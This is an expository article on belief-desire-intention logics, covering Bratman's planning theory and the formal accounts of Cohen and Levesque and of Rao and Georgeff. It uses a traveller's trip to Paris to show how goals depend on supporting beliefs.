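# How logics of action relate beliefs to goals and intentions

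## Beliefs, goals and intentions as objects of logic

Logics of belief, desire and intention are formal systems that describe a human or artificial agent by what it believes, what it wants and what it has settled on doing. Philosophers had been building logics of knowledge and belief since around 1950, and in 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman published a theory of intention centred on planning. Researchers in artificial intelligence combined the two because they needed a way to specify programs that act on their own. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque did so around 1990, as did Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, and the systems that followed are usually called BDI logics. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) surveys these systems.

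In this literature, a goal is roughly a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about. An intention is a goal, or an action serving a goal, to which the agent is committed. A logic of these attitudes specifies which combinations of them a rational agent can have. It is less clear how such a logic should treat the dependence of one attitude on another. People have many goals only because they hold certain beliefs, and they often drop a goal when they lose the belief behind it. The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri complained that the standard logics leave most of this out. A supporting belief is one whose presence or absence lets the agent activate a goal, keep it, choose it or carry it out. The support structure of a goal is the set of all its supporting beliefs, together with the role each plays and how they depend on one another.

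### A journey to Paris

Ana has promised to give a talk in Paris on Friday, and she intends to go by train. She believes that:

- the talk is scheduled;
- she is not yet in Paris;
- trains run;
- the train will get her there;
- she can afford it;
- the journey will tire her.

These beliefs do different work. The talk gives the journey its point. If Ana thought she was already in Paris, there would be nothing left to achieve. The beliefs about trains and money concern the means, and she could lose them and still want to be in Paris. The belief about tiredness supports nothing, and if anything it counts against going. Three changes or questions bring the differences out:

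1. The strike test. Ana learns of a rail strike, while flights still run. What happens to her intention to take the train, and what happens to her intention to get to Paris?
2. The cancellation test. Ana learns that the organisers have cancelled the talk, while Paris stays reachable. Does she still intend to go?
3. The tiredness test. Ana expects the journey to tire her. Does she intend to be tired?

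The obvious answers are that she looks for a flight, stays at home unless she has another reason to go to Paris, and does not intend to be tired. A logic explains these answers only if they follow from how it relates goals to beliefs, and not if the person building the model has to add them by hand for each case.

### Belief as truth in every accessible world

Logics of action use possible worlds to represent beliefs, goals and intentions. A possible world is a complete way things could be; in some logics it is a whole history, or a tree of possible futures. The worlds compatible with what Ana believes are called her accessible worlds, and "Ana believes p" is true exactly when p holds in all of them. Jaakko Hintikka worked out this reading in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) treats as the founding text of the field.

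The two questions of whether trains run on Friday and whether it rains in Paris give four possible worlds. Ana believes that trains run and has no view about the weather, so two worlds are accessible to her, both with trains but only one with rain. "Trains run" holds in both, so she believes it. Neither "it rains" nor "it does not rain" holds in both, so she believes neither. If the drivers have in fact called a strike and no trains run, the actual world is not among her accessible worlds, and her belief that trains run is false.

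If B stands for "Ana believes", then Bp is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w. Laws of belief then correspond to conditions on which worlds are accessible from which. Logics of belief usually include four such laws.

| Law | Formula | Condition on accessible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| K (distribution) | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | none |
| D (consistency) | Bp → ¬B¬p | from every world, at least one world is accessible |
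| 4 (positive introspection) | Bp → BBp | if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |

The logic with these laws is called KD45, after their labels. Law D requires at least one accessible world because any statement holds in every member of an empty set, so an agent with no accessible worlds would believe everything, contradictions included. Laws 4 and 5 mean that Ana believes that she has the beliefs she has, and believes that she lacks the ones she lacks. Together, their conditions ensure that the worlds accessible from any world Ana considers possible are the same ones that are accessible from the actual world. The condition for 4 rules out additional worlds, and the condition for 5 ensures that none are missing. A KD45 agent's beliefs can therefore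 be represented by a single non-empty set of worlds, which may or may not contain the actual one. A logic of knowledge would add the law that whatever the agent knows is true, and with it the condition that every world is accessible from itself.

Hintikka accepted positive introspection for belief, but Wolfgang Lenzen objected to it. Negative introspection is more controversial because it presupposes that an agent has a complete overview of its own information. Computer scientists who specify ideally rational agents tend to accept both introspection laws as simplifications. These laws matter little to Ana's case, where K is much more important.

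### Closure under logical consequence

K follows from the definition of belief, whatever conditions are placed on the accessible worlds. If q follows logically from p, then q is true in every possible world where p is true. So if Ana believes p, both p and q are true in all her accessible worlds, and she believes q. The same result can be derived from axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does for knowledge. Since p → q is a theorem, a standard rule of these logics gives B(p → q), and K then gives Bq from Bp. Ana also believes every logical truth, however complicated, because logical truths are true in all possible worlds.

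Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka saw early on that a person may know p and fail to notice that p entails q. One solution, from the 1970s, allows the worlds an agent considers possible to include some that are logically impossible. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed another in 1987. They keep the closed operator for implicit belief and say that an agent explicitly believes something only if the agent is also aware of it.

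Closure under logical consequence is often an acceptable idealisation for belief, but it is harder to accept for wanting. If we consider the worlds compatible with what Ana wants instead of those compatible with what she believes, the same steps show that she wants every logical consequence of anything she wants. A patient who wants to recover from an illness would then also want to have been ill.

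Tiredness is slightly different because it does not follow logically from taking a train. There are possible worlds in which Ana takes the train and arrives fresh. Whether the logic represents her as wanting to be tired depends on whether the logician allows the worlds she prefers to include some that she does not believe possible. If the logician does not allow this, she arrives tired in every preferred world in which she takes the train.

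The possible-worlds picture also does not represent reasons. Ana's beliefs about the talk, the trains and her bank balance each exclude some worlds, but the set that remains does not show which belief excluded which worlds. A second traveller could have the same beliefs and also want to be in Paris and to give the talk, but want to be in Paris for the food. The same two sets of worlds, one for belief and one for wanting, can describe both travellers until the organisers cancel the talk, when only Ana loses her reason to be in Paris. To represent the difference beforehand, a logic needs something beyond the two sets, either rules that lead from beliefs to goals or an explicit record of why the agent has the goal.

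### Action, time and obligation

Dynamic logic includes actions in its language. Computer scientists invented it to reason about programs. In an important forerunner, Tony Hoare's notation of 1969, {P}S{Q} means that if P holds before program S runs, Q holds when it finishes. An agent's actions can take the place of the program. Worlds then serve as states, and an arrow labelled "train" leads from one state to another wherever taking the train in the first could result in the second. Meyer and colleagues use one operator, Poss, for "some way of carrying out the action ends in a state where p holds", and another, After, for "every way of carrying it out does". If a rail strike removes all the arrows labelled "train", the Poss claim that Ana can take the train and end up in Paris becomes false, but the After claim that every train journey she can make ends in Paris becomes true, only because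 she can make none. Recording Ana's belief that the train will get her there therefore takes both operators. Cohen and Levesque used a linear version, in which each state has at most one successor, so the formulas describe what an agent is going to do and not just what it could do.

Temporal logic does not name actions but adds operators for "eventually", "from now on" and "until". In its linear form, each world has a single future, and Ana is uncertain about Friday because several such worlds are accessible to her. In its branching form, the present moment has one past and many possible futures, like a tree, and each complete path through the tree is a history. "Ana will be in Paris on Friday" may be true on one history and false on another through the same moment. Branching time can separate what Ana does not know from what is still open to her, since she may be certain that she could go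 by train or by plane but not have decided which. STIT logic, a logic of agency built on the operator "the agent sees to it that", uses the same tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), an agent in STIT usually cannot select one future as the actual one but can rule out some futures by acting.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, applies the possible-worlds approach to norms. Each world has its ideal alternatives, in which everything goes as the norms require. "It ought to be that p", written Op, is true when p holds in all of them, and p is permitted when it holds in at least one. Standard deontic logic assumes that there is always at least one ideal alternative, which gives O the law D, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Op does not imply p, since people break promises. Ana gives her promised talk in every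 ideal world, whether or not she gives it in the actual one. Closure causes trouble here too. "It ought to be that p and q" implies "it ought to be that p", and the textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* traces the Good Samaritan paradox to this step. The paradox is that if it ought to be that robbers have beaten a man and a passer-by helps him, then it ought to be that robbers have beaten him.

### Bratman's planning theory

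None of this formalism settles what an intention is. On the older view, an intention consists only of desires and beliefs: Ana's intention to take the train would consist in her wanting to be in Paris and believing, in the right way, that the train will take her there. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects this reduction, which he attributes to Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland. He developed the alternative at length in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

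He starts by asking why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own activities on other days. Deciding some things in advance helps with both problems. People mostly settle on partial plans and leave the details for later. Intentions are the elements of these plans, and they differ from ordinary desires in four ways.

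Intentions control conduct. A desire is one influence among others on what an agent does, whereas an agent who still has an intention when the time comes, and sees that it has come, will normally act on it or at least try. Intentions also resist reconsideration, with what Bratman's book calls "a characteristic stability or inertia" (quoted in Makowski 2016, *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*). The other two roles concern further reasoning, and Bratman illustrates them in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) with a Sunday evening flight home to San Francisco. Having settled on the flight, he must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, so the intention prompts means-end reasoning. His plans also rule out some options before he weighs their merits. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he plans to see a friend then, so he compares only the taxi and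 the bus on speed, convenience and cost.

The screening role depends on a consistency requirement that applies to intentions but not to desires. A person can sensibly want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing that there is no time for both, but intending both with that knowledge would be irrational. In Bratman's terms, intentions should be strongly consistent, meaning that the agent should be able to carry out all of its plans in a world where its beliefs are true.

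Bratman concludes from this that an agent can aim at something, and do it intentionally, without intending it in the sense that belongs to planning. Suppose someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. She knows that the machines are linked so that she cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is reasonable if each is difficult to hit, and if she hits the first by skill, she hits it intentionally. But Bratman argues that she cannot have intended to hit it. By symmetry she would also have intended to hit the second, and it would be irrational to intend both when she knows she cannot hit both.

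The case against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires is partly direct. An agent whose beliefs and desires make two options equally attractive may still settle on one and plan around it, and so form an intention that its beliefs and desires did not favour over the other. Most of the argument in the 1984 paper is indirect, and shows how much a theory can explain by treating intention as a distinct state of mind. A determined reductionist could answer that a sufficiently elaborate complex of beliefs and desires would explain the same things. Work in logic took a similar approach. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined intention in terms of belief and preference, which Meyer and colleagues call surprising given Bratman's arguments. Castelfranchi and Paglieri also disagree with Bratman, and treat an intention as a goal that has passed through several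 stages of processing, each with its own supporting beliefs.

Bratman gave no formal semantics, but he did discuss in detail how changes of belief affect intentions. A new belief that the intended act is impossible obliges the agent to reconsider. Discovering a further reason for the act normally does not. Other changes count against the act but leave it possible. For example, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected, though she can still afford them. Bratman calls this a prima facie trigger for reconsideration. Reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans, so it can be reasonable for her to go in, even if she would have changed her mind had she stopped to think. Whether it is reasonable depends on how well her habits of reconsidering serve her over the long run. One awkward consequence is that an agent can lose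 a belief that helped to justify an intention and still reasonably keep the intention.

This theory handles the strike test well. Ana can no longer rationally intend to take the train. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. On its account, when an agent abandons a plan but still intends the end it served, the larger plan lacks a means, and the agent normally searches for another. Ana can now consider the flight, which her plan to go by train had ruled out.

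The cancellation test gives a less clear result. Ana has to drop her intention to give the talk, because the talk will not take place. She can still make the journey, and on the 1992 account the loss of its purpose looks like a trigger for reconsidering it, though one so strong that anyone with sensible habits would respond to it. Meyer and colleagues, summarising Bratman, give the more direct rule that an agent gives up an intention when it abandons another intention that the first one served. Under that rule, Ana need not deliberate. Makowski objects that Bratman deliberately set aside the cases in which people drop an intention without reconsidering it, and Ana's trip may well be such a case.

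Ana expects to arrive tired, but this expectation plays none of the roles of an intention. She does not look for ways to make sure she arrives tired, and her plans do not rule out sleeping in a quiet carriage if she finds one.

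## Cohen and Levesque: intention defined from belief and preference

Cohen and Levesque meant their 1990 logic both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. It has no basic operator for intention and instead defines it from belief, preference, action and time, the kind of reduction that Bratman rejected. The definition relies heavily on time, since to intend something is, roughly, to prefer it and to keep preferring it until one of a few listed conditions holds. Those conditions largely determine how a goal depends on beliefs.

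### Histories, beliefs and preferences

A possible world in this logic is a whole history in linear time. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes it as a function from the integers, which stand for moments, to events.

Belief, written B, works as in the KD45 logic. A further relation picks out the histories Ana prefers, and Pref p is true when p holds in all of those. (Cohen and Levesque's own name for this operator was Goal.) There must be at least one preferred history. The constraint called realism adds that every preferred history is also one the agent believes possible. Together these give a chain of implications:

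Bp → Pref p → ¬Pref ¬p → ¬B¬p

Ana prefers everything she believes and considers everything she prefers possible. The constraint is there for the second result, which stops an agent from pursuing what it believes to be impossible. But it is odd that she prefers everything she believes. If Ana believes that it is raining in Paris, it is raining now in every history she considers possible. She has to choose her preferred histories from among these, so she "prefers" that it is raining. Meyer and colleagues point out that she may still prefer the rain to stop. That helps with beliefs about the present, but if she believes that it will rain all weekend, she prefers that too. For the same reason, she prefers to arrive tired, which is how the problem of side effects arises in this logic.

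Much of the oddity comes from the word "prefer". Meyer and colleagues suggest reading this kind of preference as a desire already filtered by the agent's beliefs about feasibility. Ana's preferred histories are then the best ones she thinks she can have, so they contain whatever she takes as given. But this reading makes the logic less useful for studying support, because the filtering is one of the main ways beliefs affect desires, and it happens before the logic begins. The logic therefore can't distinguish a wish Ana gave up as hopeless from one she never had.

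Sadek, one of the few researchers to develop the 1990 theory directly, proposed a weaker constraint called weak realism, which requires only that the agent believe at least one of the preferred histories possible. (Meyer and colleagues call the original constraint strong realism, a name they also give to a different constraint of Rao and Georgeff's.) Suppose Ana believes that there is a strike. Under weak realism, her preferred histories may include one with a strike, in which she flies, and one without, in which she takes the train. She then prefers neither that there be a strike nor that there be none. So Bp no longer implies Pref p, but it still implies ¬Pref ¬p, which means that she cannot prefer that something be false while believing it true.

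### From preference to intention

Three definitions lead from preference to intention. In the table, Fp means that p holds now or at some later moment, and Gp means that p holds from now on. "x Before y" means that whenever y comes to hold, x has held by then. The definitions follow Meyer and colleagues' slightly simplified version, except that the persistence clause follows Herzig and Lorini (2009) in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*.

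| Attitude | Definition | Ana's goal of being in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal | AGoal p = Pref Fp ∧ B¬p | She prefers to be there at some point and believes she is not there now |
| Persistent goal | PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ ((Bp ∨ BG¬p) Before ¬AGoal p) | She does not lose this goal unless by then she has believed that she is in Paris or that she never will be |
| Intention | Intend p = PGoal p ∧ BF∃a Happ(a)p | She also believes that she will at some point do something that gets her there |

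Ana's achievement goal requires her to believe that she is not yet in Paris, and her intention requires her to believe that some action of hers will take her there. If she stops believing that any route will work but does not conclude that Paris is impossible to reach, she loses the intention but keeps the persistent goal.

The original definitions of intention are more elaborate. As Creel and colleagues set them out, to intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If Ana dozes off on a local train that turns out to be going to Paris, she gets there without having done what she intended. To intend a state of affairs is to have the persistent goal of having done something that brings it about, after believing that some action of one's own was about to do so. The belief about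 the means is part of what the agent aims at in this version, rather than a condition the agent must already satisfy, as in the simplified one.

In both versions, whether Ana has a persistent goal today depends on what happens later. If she drops the trip on a whim tomorrow, she did not have the persistent goal today, however resolved she felt. She may also be wrong about whether she has one. Meyer and colleagues add two conditions that make an agent's beliefs about its own preferences correct and complete, and they conclude that its beliefs about its persistent goals and intentions are correct and complete too. This follows for achievement goals, but for persistent goals it seems to require a further assumption, because the two conditions do not connect what Ana expects to happen with what actually happens.

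### Goals the agent could never know it had achieved

Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin revised the definition of an achievement goal. In their version, which Meyer and colleagues reproduce, the agent prefers that it will come to *believe* p, and does not believe p yet:

AGoal p = Pref F Bp ∧ ¬Bp

They argue that agents are supposed to give up a goal eventually, and can do so only when they believe they have achieved it. They illustrate this with a general who sends a message to another general. He believes that the message has not arrived yet and that he will never find out whether it has. Under the 1990 definition, he can have the achievement goal that the message arrives, while believing that he will never be able to give it up as achieved. Under the revised definition he cannot have that goal, because he believes that he will never believe the message has arrived, and so by realism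 he prefers no history in which he comes to believe it.

Herzig and Lorini give a purely logical example of the same problem. The 1990 definition lets an agent have the goal that p is true and that the agent does not believe p. For example, Ana might want her colleagues to be planning a party for her without her suspecting it. She can never believe that she has achieved this goal, because if she believed they were planning the party, the goal would not be met.

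It is not obvious that the revision should exclude these goals. People write wills and send messages they expect no answer to, and it seems natural to say that they want the money or the message to arrive. The other half of the revision is easier to accept. Suppose Ana cannot remember whether she has bought a ticket. Under the 1990 definition, she cannot have the achievement goal of having one, because she does not believe that she lacks one. Under Herzig and Longin's version she can, because it only requires that she does not already believe she has one.

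Other revisions concern the link between the goal and the agent's own action. Sadek and Bretier observed that Ana may intend to have a ticket by asking a colleague to buy it, so they required only that some action of hers eventually be followed by the result. They also discussed a much stronger definition, in which an agent prefers to take every action that it believes would lead to the goal. Critics including Herzig objected that this commits the agent to illegal and ruinous means. In Meyer and colleagues' example, applied here to Ana, she might have to steal a car because the trains are on strike.

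Herzig and Lorini add that their rough version of the 1990 definition does not require the action to cause the result. Someone who wants sunshine and always has breakfast just before sunrise would count as intending the sun to come up. Herzig and Lorini replace the clause about action with a requirement that the agent believe p will not come about through anyone or anything else, including nature. On this account, every intention rests partly on the belief that the outcome is up to oneself.

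### The escape condition

Under the definitions so far, only two beliefs can release an agent from a persistent goal: that it has achieved the goal, or that it never will. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent of this kind fanatically committed, and contrast it with one whose commitment is relativised. The relativised version adds a further proposition q, the escape condition:

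PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ ((Bp ∨ BG¬p ∨ q) Before ¬AGoal p)

Meyer and colleagues use an example to explain why an agent needs the condition q. A student comes back to his dormitory late at night without a key. He wants to get in, so he forms the goal of climbing the wall. Then another student opens the door. A fanatically committed agent would still have to climb the wall, because he has not climbed it yet and still could. If q is "someone has opened the door", the student can drop the goal and walk in.

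He does not have to, though. Meyer and colleagues' gloss is that the agent abandons the goal once the condition becomes true, but the formula is weaker. It restricts when the goal may disappear and never requires it to. What forces a goal out in the other two cases is the rest of the theory:

- If Ana believes p, consistency of belief means that she does not believe ¬p. An achievement goal requires belief in ¬p, so the goal is gone.
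- If Ana believes that p will never hold, realism gives Pref G¬p. Since her preferences are consistent, Pref Fp is false, and again the goal is gone. Weak realism is enough for this step.

No such argument applies to q. A student who sees the open door and climbs the wall anyway satisfies the definition just as well as one who walks in.

Cohen and Levesque write in their abstract that agents can adopt intentions "relative to a background of relevant beliefs and other intentions or goals". This background is the closest thing in their logic to a reason for having a goal. The wording also suggests that q should describe the agent's state of mind. If q is the fact that the door is open, the student is free to drop his goal even with his back turned. It makes more sense to let q be the proposition that he believes the door is open or, for Ana, that she believes the organisers have cancelled the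 talk.

Even so, q is a single proposition with no internal structure. If q is a contradiction, the agent is fanatically committed. If q is a tautology, any achievement goal counts as persistent, even one the agent drops a moment later. The modeller chooses any condition in between. If Ana would stay at home on learning either that the talk was off or that the fare had tripled, the modeller can join the two beliefs with "or". If she also had a friend to see in Paris, and either purpose would be enough reason to go, the modeller can join the loss of both with "and". The logic does not derive these combinations, and does not distinguish a belief about the journey's purpose from one about its cost. Meyer and colleagues leave q out of their main definition, remarking that such a general condition makes it hard to get beyond specific cases.

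Linear time creates a deeper difficulty. Suppose the talk goes ahead, and both Ana and the traveller who is going to Paris for the food keep their goal until they arrive. Both then satisfy the definition with no escape condition. Adding one only makes the definition easier to satisfy, so both also satisfy it for every q. Each therefore has a persistent goal relative to the talk and another relative to the food. The definition describes what happens in one history, whereas a reason also concerns what the agent would have done in others. The modeller can label Ana's goal with the right q, but in a history where nothing goes wrong, the label makes no difference to what is true of her.

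### The strike and the cancellation

Let *paris* mean that Ana is in Paris in time for Friday, and *train* that she has travelled there by train in time. She starts with both as persistent goals. If there is an escape condition, it is that she believes the organisers have cancelled the talk.

| What Ana learns | Goal | Without an escape condition | With the escape condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trains will run before Friday | *train* | must drop | must drop |
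| No trains will run before Friday | *paris* | must keep | must keep |
| The organisers have cancelled the talk | *train* | must keep | may drop |
| The organisers have cancelled the talk | *paris* | must keep | may drop |

The logic handles the strike well. Ana comes to believe G¬*train*, so by realism she no longer prefers any history in which she arrives by train. She does not believe G¬*paris*, because flights still run, so by the persistence clause she keeps the goal of being in Paris. The escape condition is not needed. But the logic does not explain her move to the flight. In the simplified version, Ana still intends to be in Paris only if she believes she will do something that gets her there, and no principle makes her look for another way when she can no longer take the train.

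If the goal has no escape condition, Ana must keep it when the talk is cancelled, because she believes neither that she is in Paris nor that she never will be. She therefore still has to travel there. With the escape condition, the logic allows her to stay at home but equally allows her to go. The expected answer is that she stays at home unless she has another reason to be in Paris, and the logic does not give this answer because it has no way to represent the other reason.

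The modeller also has to attach the escape condition to both goals. If only *paris* has it, Ana can't drop *paris* while she has to keep *train*, because arriving by train entails being in Paris and preference is closed under logical consequence. The modeller can repeat the condition for *train*, or can make dropping *paris* the escape condition for *train*, in which case Ana has to drop both at the same moment. Either way, the modeller has to write the dependence of the means on the end into the model by hand.

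Including the purpose in the goal also leaves open whether Ana stops preferring to be in Paris. If her persistent goal is to be in Paris and give the talk there, she must drop it when the cancellation makes it impossible, but being in Paris is still possible on its own.

Herzig and Lorini tried to do without q. They add principles for how beliefs and preferences change when something happens, mainly that an agent's new preferred histories are its old ones carried forward past the event. Instead of defining persistence, they can then prove that an achievement goal survives any event that occurs in at least one of the agent's preferred histories, unless the agent comes to believe that it has achieved the goal. The proof assumes that events are public and that the agent learns nothing from an event except that it happened. It also does not cover Ana's two cases. If her preferred histories are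 ones in which she takes the train and gives the talk, none of them contains a strike or a cancellation. For such surprises, Herzig and Lorini say the agent must revise its goals, and its beliefs too if it had thought the event impossible. They leave this revision unspecified, as q was, but it at least starts from what the agent has learned.

### Singh's objections

The computer scientist Munindar Singh criticised the theory twice. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh (1991) argues that commitment should lead an agent to persist in ordinary circumstances but is not itself persistence. His example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises that he does not want to suffer through the training. Joe has not reached Mars and does not think it impossible. Singh takes the escape condition to apply when the agent's reason for the intention has lapsed. He argues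 that this does not help, because Joe's reason was to get into the history books, and Joe still wants that.

Formally, q may be any proposition, including "Joe finds the training unbearable", so the escape condition can cover Joe's case. But q then represents whatever would make the agent stop, and no longer shows the agent's reason for having the goal. If the escape condition is limited to the loss of that reason, it is too narrow for Joe.

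Singh mainly argues that the theory has no good justification for the conditions it lists. A goal is no longer worth pursuing once the agent has achieved it or cannot achieve it, so the principle behind the two conditions seems to be that an agent should intend something for as long as doing so is useful. Singh calls this a tautology and says it makes intentions redundant, because an agent that follows it has to work out what is best at every moment, which is the effort that intentions were meant to save. The argument is more convincing against the justification than against the definition, which does hold Joe to his plan after it has stopped being useful.

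Singh's alternative takes commitment as basic and gives it a degree. An agent intends p if it has any positive commitment to p, and the degree should match the benefit the agent expected when it last deliberated. It reconsiders only when it has put in effort well above that level or has run out of cheap and safe means. Someone committed to being at the airport by six will try several taxis, then perhaps rent a car, but should not hijack a bus. It follows that a rational agent ought not to be more committed to its means than to its ends. If Ana's commitment to being in Paris falls to nothing, so should her commitment to taking the train there. The escape condition lacks such a general principle linking means to ends, but the principle does not explain why the cancellation lowers her commitment to Paris in the first place.

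Singh's critique of 1992 is more technical. Creel and colleagues report three objections and answer each by changing the theory.

The first concerns a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's that links persistent goals to outcomes. Suppose Ana has the persistent goal that it snows in Paris in June, never comes to believe this impossible, and is always right when she believes that it is snowing. The theory also assumes that no agent pursues a goal forever, so she eventually drops the goal. She can do so only because she believes that it is snowing, and since she is right about snow, it snows, though she has done nothing to bring it about. With an escape condition the argument fails, because she may have dropped the goal for another reason. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that an agent that never comes to think its goal impossible will eventually form an intention to act on it at once. This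 rules out the idle agent, but an intention of that kind includes the belief that a particular action is about to succeed. The new assumption therefore guarantees that Ana will one day have a plan for snow that she is sure will work.

Singh also showed that, under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having just done it, and an agent can have that goal only if it believes it has not just done the action. Someone who has just rung an alarm therefore cannot intend to ring it again. Creel and colleagues reply that agents intend actions for the sake of some outcome, and that the outcomes differ. The second ring warns the people who are within earshot by then, and each stroke of a lumberjack's axe makes a deeper cut. They therefore add an expected outcome to the definition of intending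 an action, so that no agent intends an action purely for its own sake. This brings the theory closer to representing what an action is for, but the definition requires only that there be some outcome. It does not connect that outcome with the agent's other goals or with its grounds for having them.

The last objection concerns agents with several things to do. The 1990 definition requires Ana to believe, just before she begins, that the whole sequence of actions is about to happen. If she sets out for Paris and makes an unplanned stop to buy a present, then by this definition she has not fulfilled her intention, even though she arrives. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is a commitment to bringing something about oneself, with or without a plan. A strong intention adds the belief that one is now doing what will bring it about. Ana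 can have many weak intentions and fit their steps together as she goes.

Weak intentions allow for partial plans, which Bratman regarded as the normal case, but their definition does not describe how an agent fills in such plans. Meyer and colleagues consider this a central omission. On Bratman's account, Ana first intends to go to Paris, then to go by train rather than by plane, then to take a taxi to the station, and each intention refines the one before. The 1990 logic can represent all of these intentions, but not that she has one because of another. Meyer and colleagues suggest that dynamic epistemic logics, which model how information changes an agent's beliefs, might supply the missing steps, but they leave this to future research.

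## Rao and Georgeff: belief, goal and intention as separate attitudes

Cohen and Levesque built intention out of belief and preference, so whether Ana intends something today depends on what she prefers tomorrow. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic follows Bratman more closely. It gives belief, goal and intention each a basic operator and connects them with axioms. Separate axioms, which differ between kinds of agent, determine how long an agent keeps an intention. Rao and Georgeff also changed the possible worlds from single histories to trees.

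### Trees of possible futures

Each world is a branching-time tree, and Ana narrows down its branches by acting. Each step along a branch is labelled with an event and whether it succeeded or failed, because an agent chooses what to attempt but the environment determines the outcome. In Rao and Georgeff's example, robbing a bank, trying and failing to rob it, and never trying have different consequences, so the logic has to distinguish them.

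The operators "optional" and "inevitable" describe the paths that lead forward from a moment in the tree. With F for "eventually", as before, optional(F p) is true at a moment if p comes to hold on at least one path from there, and inevitable(F p) is true if p comes to hold on every such path.

Rao and Georgeff represent Ana's ignorance with separate worlds rather than separate branches. Suppose she does not know whether it is raining in Paris, but believes she could take the train, fly or stay at home. Two worlds are then accessible to her, one with rain and one without, and each is a tree with all three branches. They compare this with a decision tree, in which the arcs from a chance node correspond to different worlds and the arcs from a decision node to different branches within one world. A logic of linear histories represents both her ignorance and her options as several accessible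 histories.

The operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND each have their own set of accessible worlds, and an agent believes, has as a goal or intends whatever holds in every world of the corresponding set. Belief obeys the KD45 laws, while goal and intention obey K and D. Rao and Georgeff use "goal" to mean a desire the agent has chosen. Goals must be consistent with one another, unlike desires in general. All three attitudes are closed under logical consequence, and Ana intends every logical truth. Rao and Georgeff accept this as a defect their logic shares with most possible-worlds logics.

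### Strong realism

In this logic, an agent arrives at its intentions by removing branches from the trees it believes possible. From each tree, it first removes the branches it does not want, which leaves a goal-accessible tree. It then removes the branches it has decided against, which leaves an intention-accessible tree.

```
BELIEF                    GOAL                      INTENTION

now -+- train -- Paris    now -+- train -- Paris    now --- train -- Paris
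     |                         |
     +- plane -- Paris         +- plane -- Paris
     |
     +- stay --- home
```

A tree cut from another in this way is a sub-world of it. All its paths are paths of the larger tree, and the facts at each moment are the same. Strong realism is the requirement that every belief-accessible world have a goal-accessible sub-world. Write B(w, t) and G(w, t) for the worlds accessible from world w at time t for belief and for goals, and v ⊑ u for "v is a sub-world of u". The condition is then:

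for every u in B(w, t) there is a v in G(w, t) such that v ⊑ u

A parallel condition connects goals with intentions. Together they make two axioms valid:

- GOAL(α) → BEL(α)
- INTEND(α) → GOAL(α)

Here α stands only for what Rao and Georgeff call O-formulas, which have no positive occurrences of "inevitable" and no negative occurrences of "optional" outside BEL, GOAL or INTEND. An O-formula can describe present facts and what is still possible, but it cannot rule out any possible future. Adding branches to a tree therefore never makes an O-formula false.

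The proof of the first axiom uses this property. Suppose Ana has the goal optional(F *paris*), and take any tree she believes possible. That tree has a goal-accessible sub-world containing a path to Paris, and the path also belongs to the larger tree. Every tree she believes possible therefore contains a path to Paris, so she believes optional(F *paris*). The argument fails for "inevitable". Every path in the goal tree above leads to Paris, but one path in the belief tree does not. Ana can therefore have the goal that she will inevitably be in Paris while believing only that she can be.

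Each such goal thus implies one supporting belief, that what the agent wants is possible, and the modeller does not have to add it case by case. This belief is weak, because a path counts no matter who performs the events on it or whether the agent can bring it about. Someone who believes that her lottery ticket could win believes that being rich is an option in this sense, so strong realism allows her to have it as a goal.

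### Goal implies belief, and belief implies goal

Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, Ana prefers whatever she believes to be true, and Rao and Georgeff's axiom looks like the converse. Meyer and colleagues call this confusing and attribute it to the different models of time. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, time is linear and the agent doesn't know which history it is in, whereas in Rao and Georgeff's logic, time branches and the branches are the agent's options.

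Suppose the two principles were swapped. In the linear logic, "goal implies belief" would make Ana believe that everything she prefers to happen will happen. In the branching logic, "belief implies goal" would prevent her goals from excluding any option she believes is open. She believes that staying at home is open, so it would have to be open in every goal-accessible tree too, and she could not have the goal of inevitably being in Paris.

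Under both constraints, an agent cannot aim at what it believes impossible. The constraints differ when the agent is unsure. Suppose Ana hears a rumour of a strike and no longer knows whether trains will run. She arrives by train in some of the histories she considers possible, so in Cohen and Levesque's logic she can still prefer to go by train. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, one of the trees she considers possible now has no train branch, and neither does any sub-world of that tree, so she cannot have going by train as a goal until she finds out more. Rao and Georgeff require her to believe that the goal is achievable, whereas Cohen and Levesque require only that she not believe it impossible. Rao and Georgeff's requirement seems too demanding, since people do set out for the station in spite of rumours.

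### The asymmetry thesis

The principle that Rao and Georgeff call the asymmetry thesis comes from Bratman's 1987 book and applies directly to Ana's case. It is irrational for her to intend to be in Paris while believing that she will not be there, but it need not be irrational for her to intend to be there without believing that she will.

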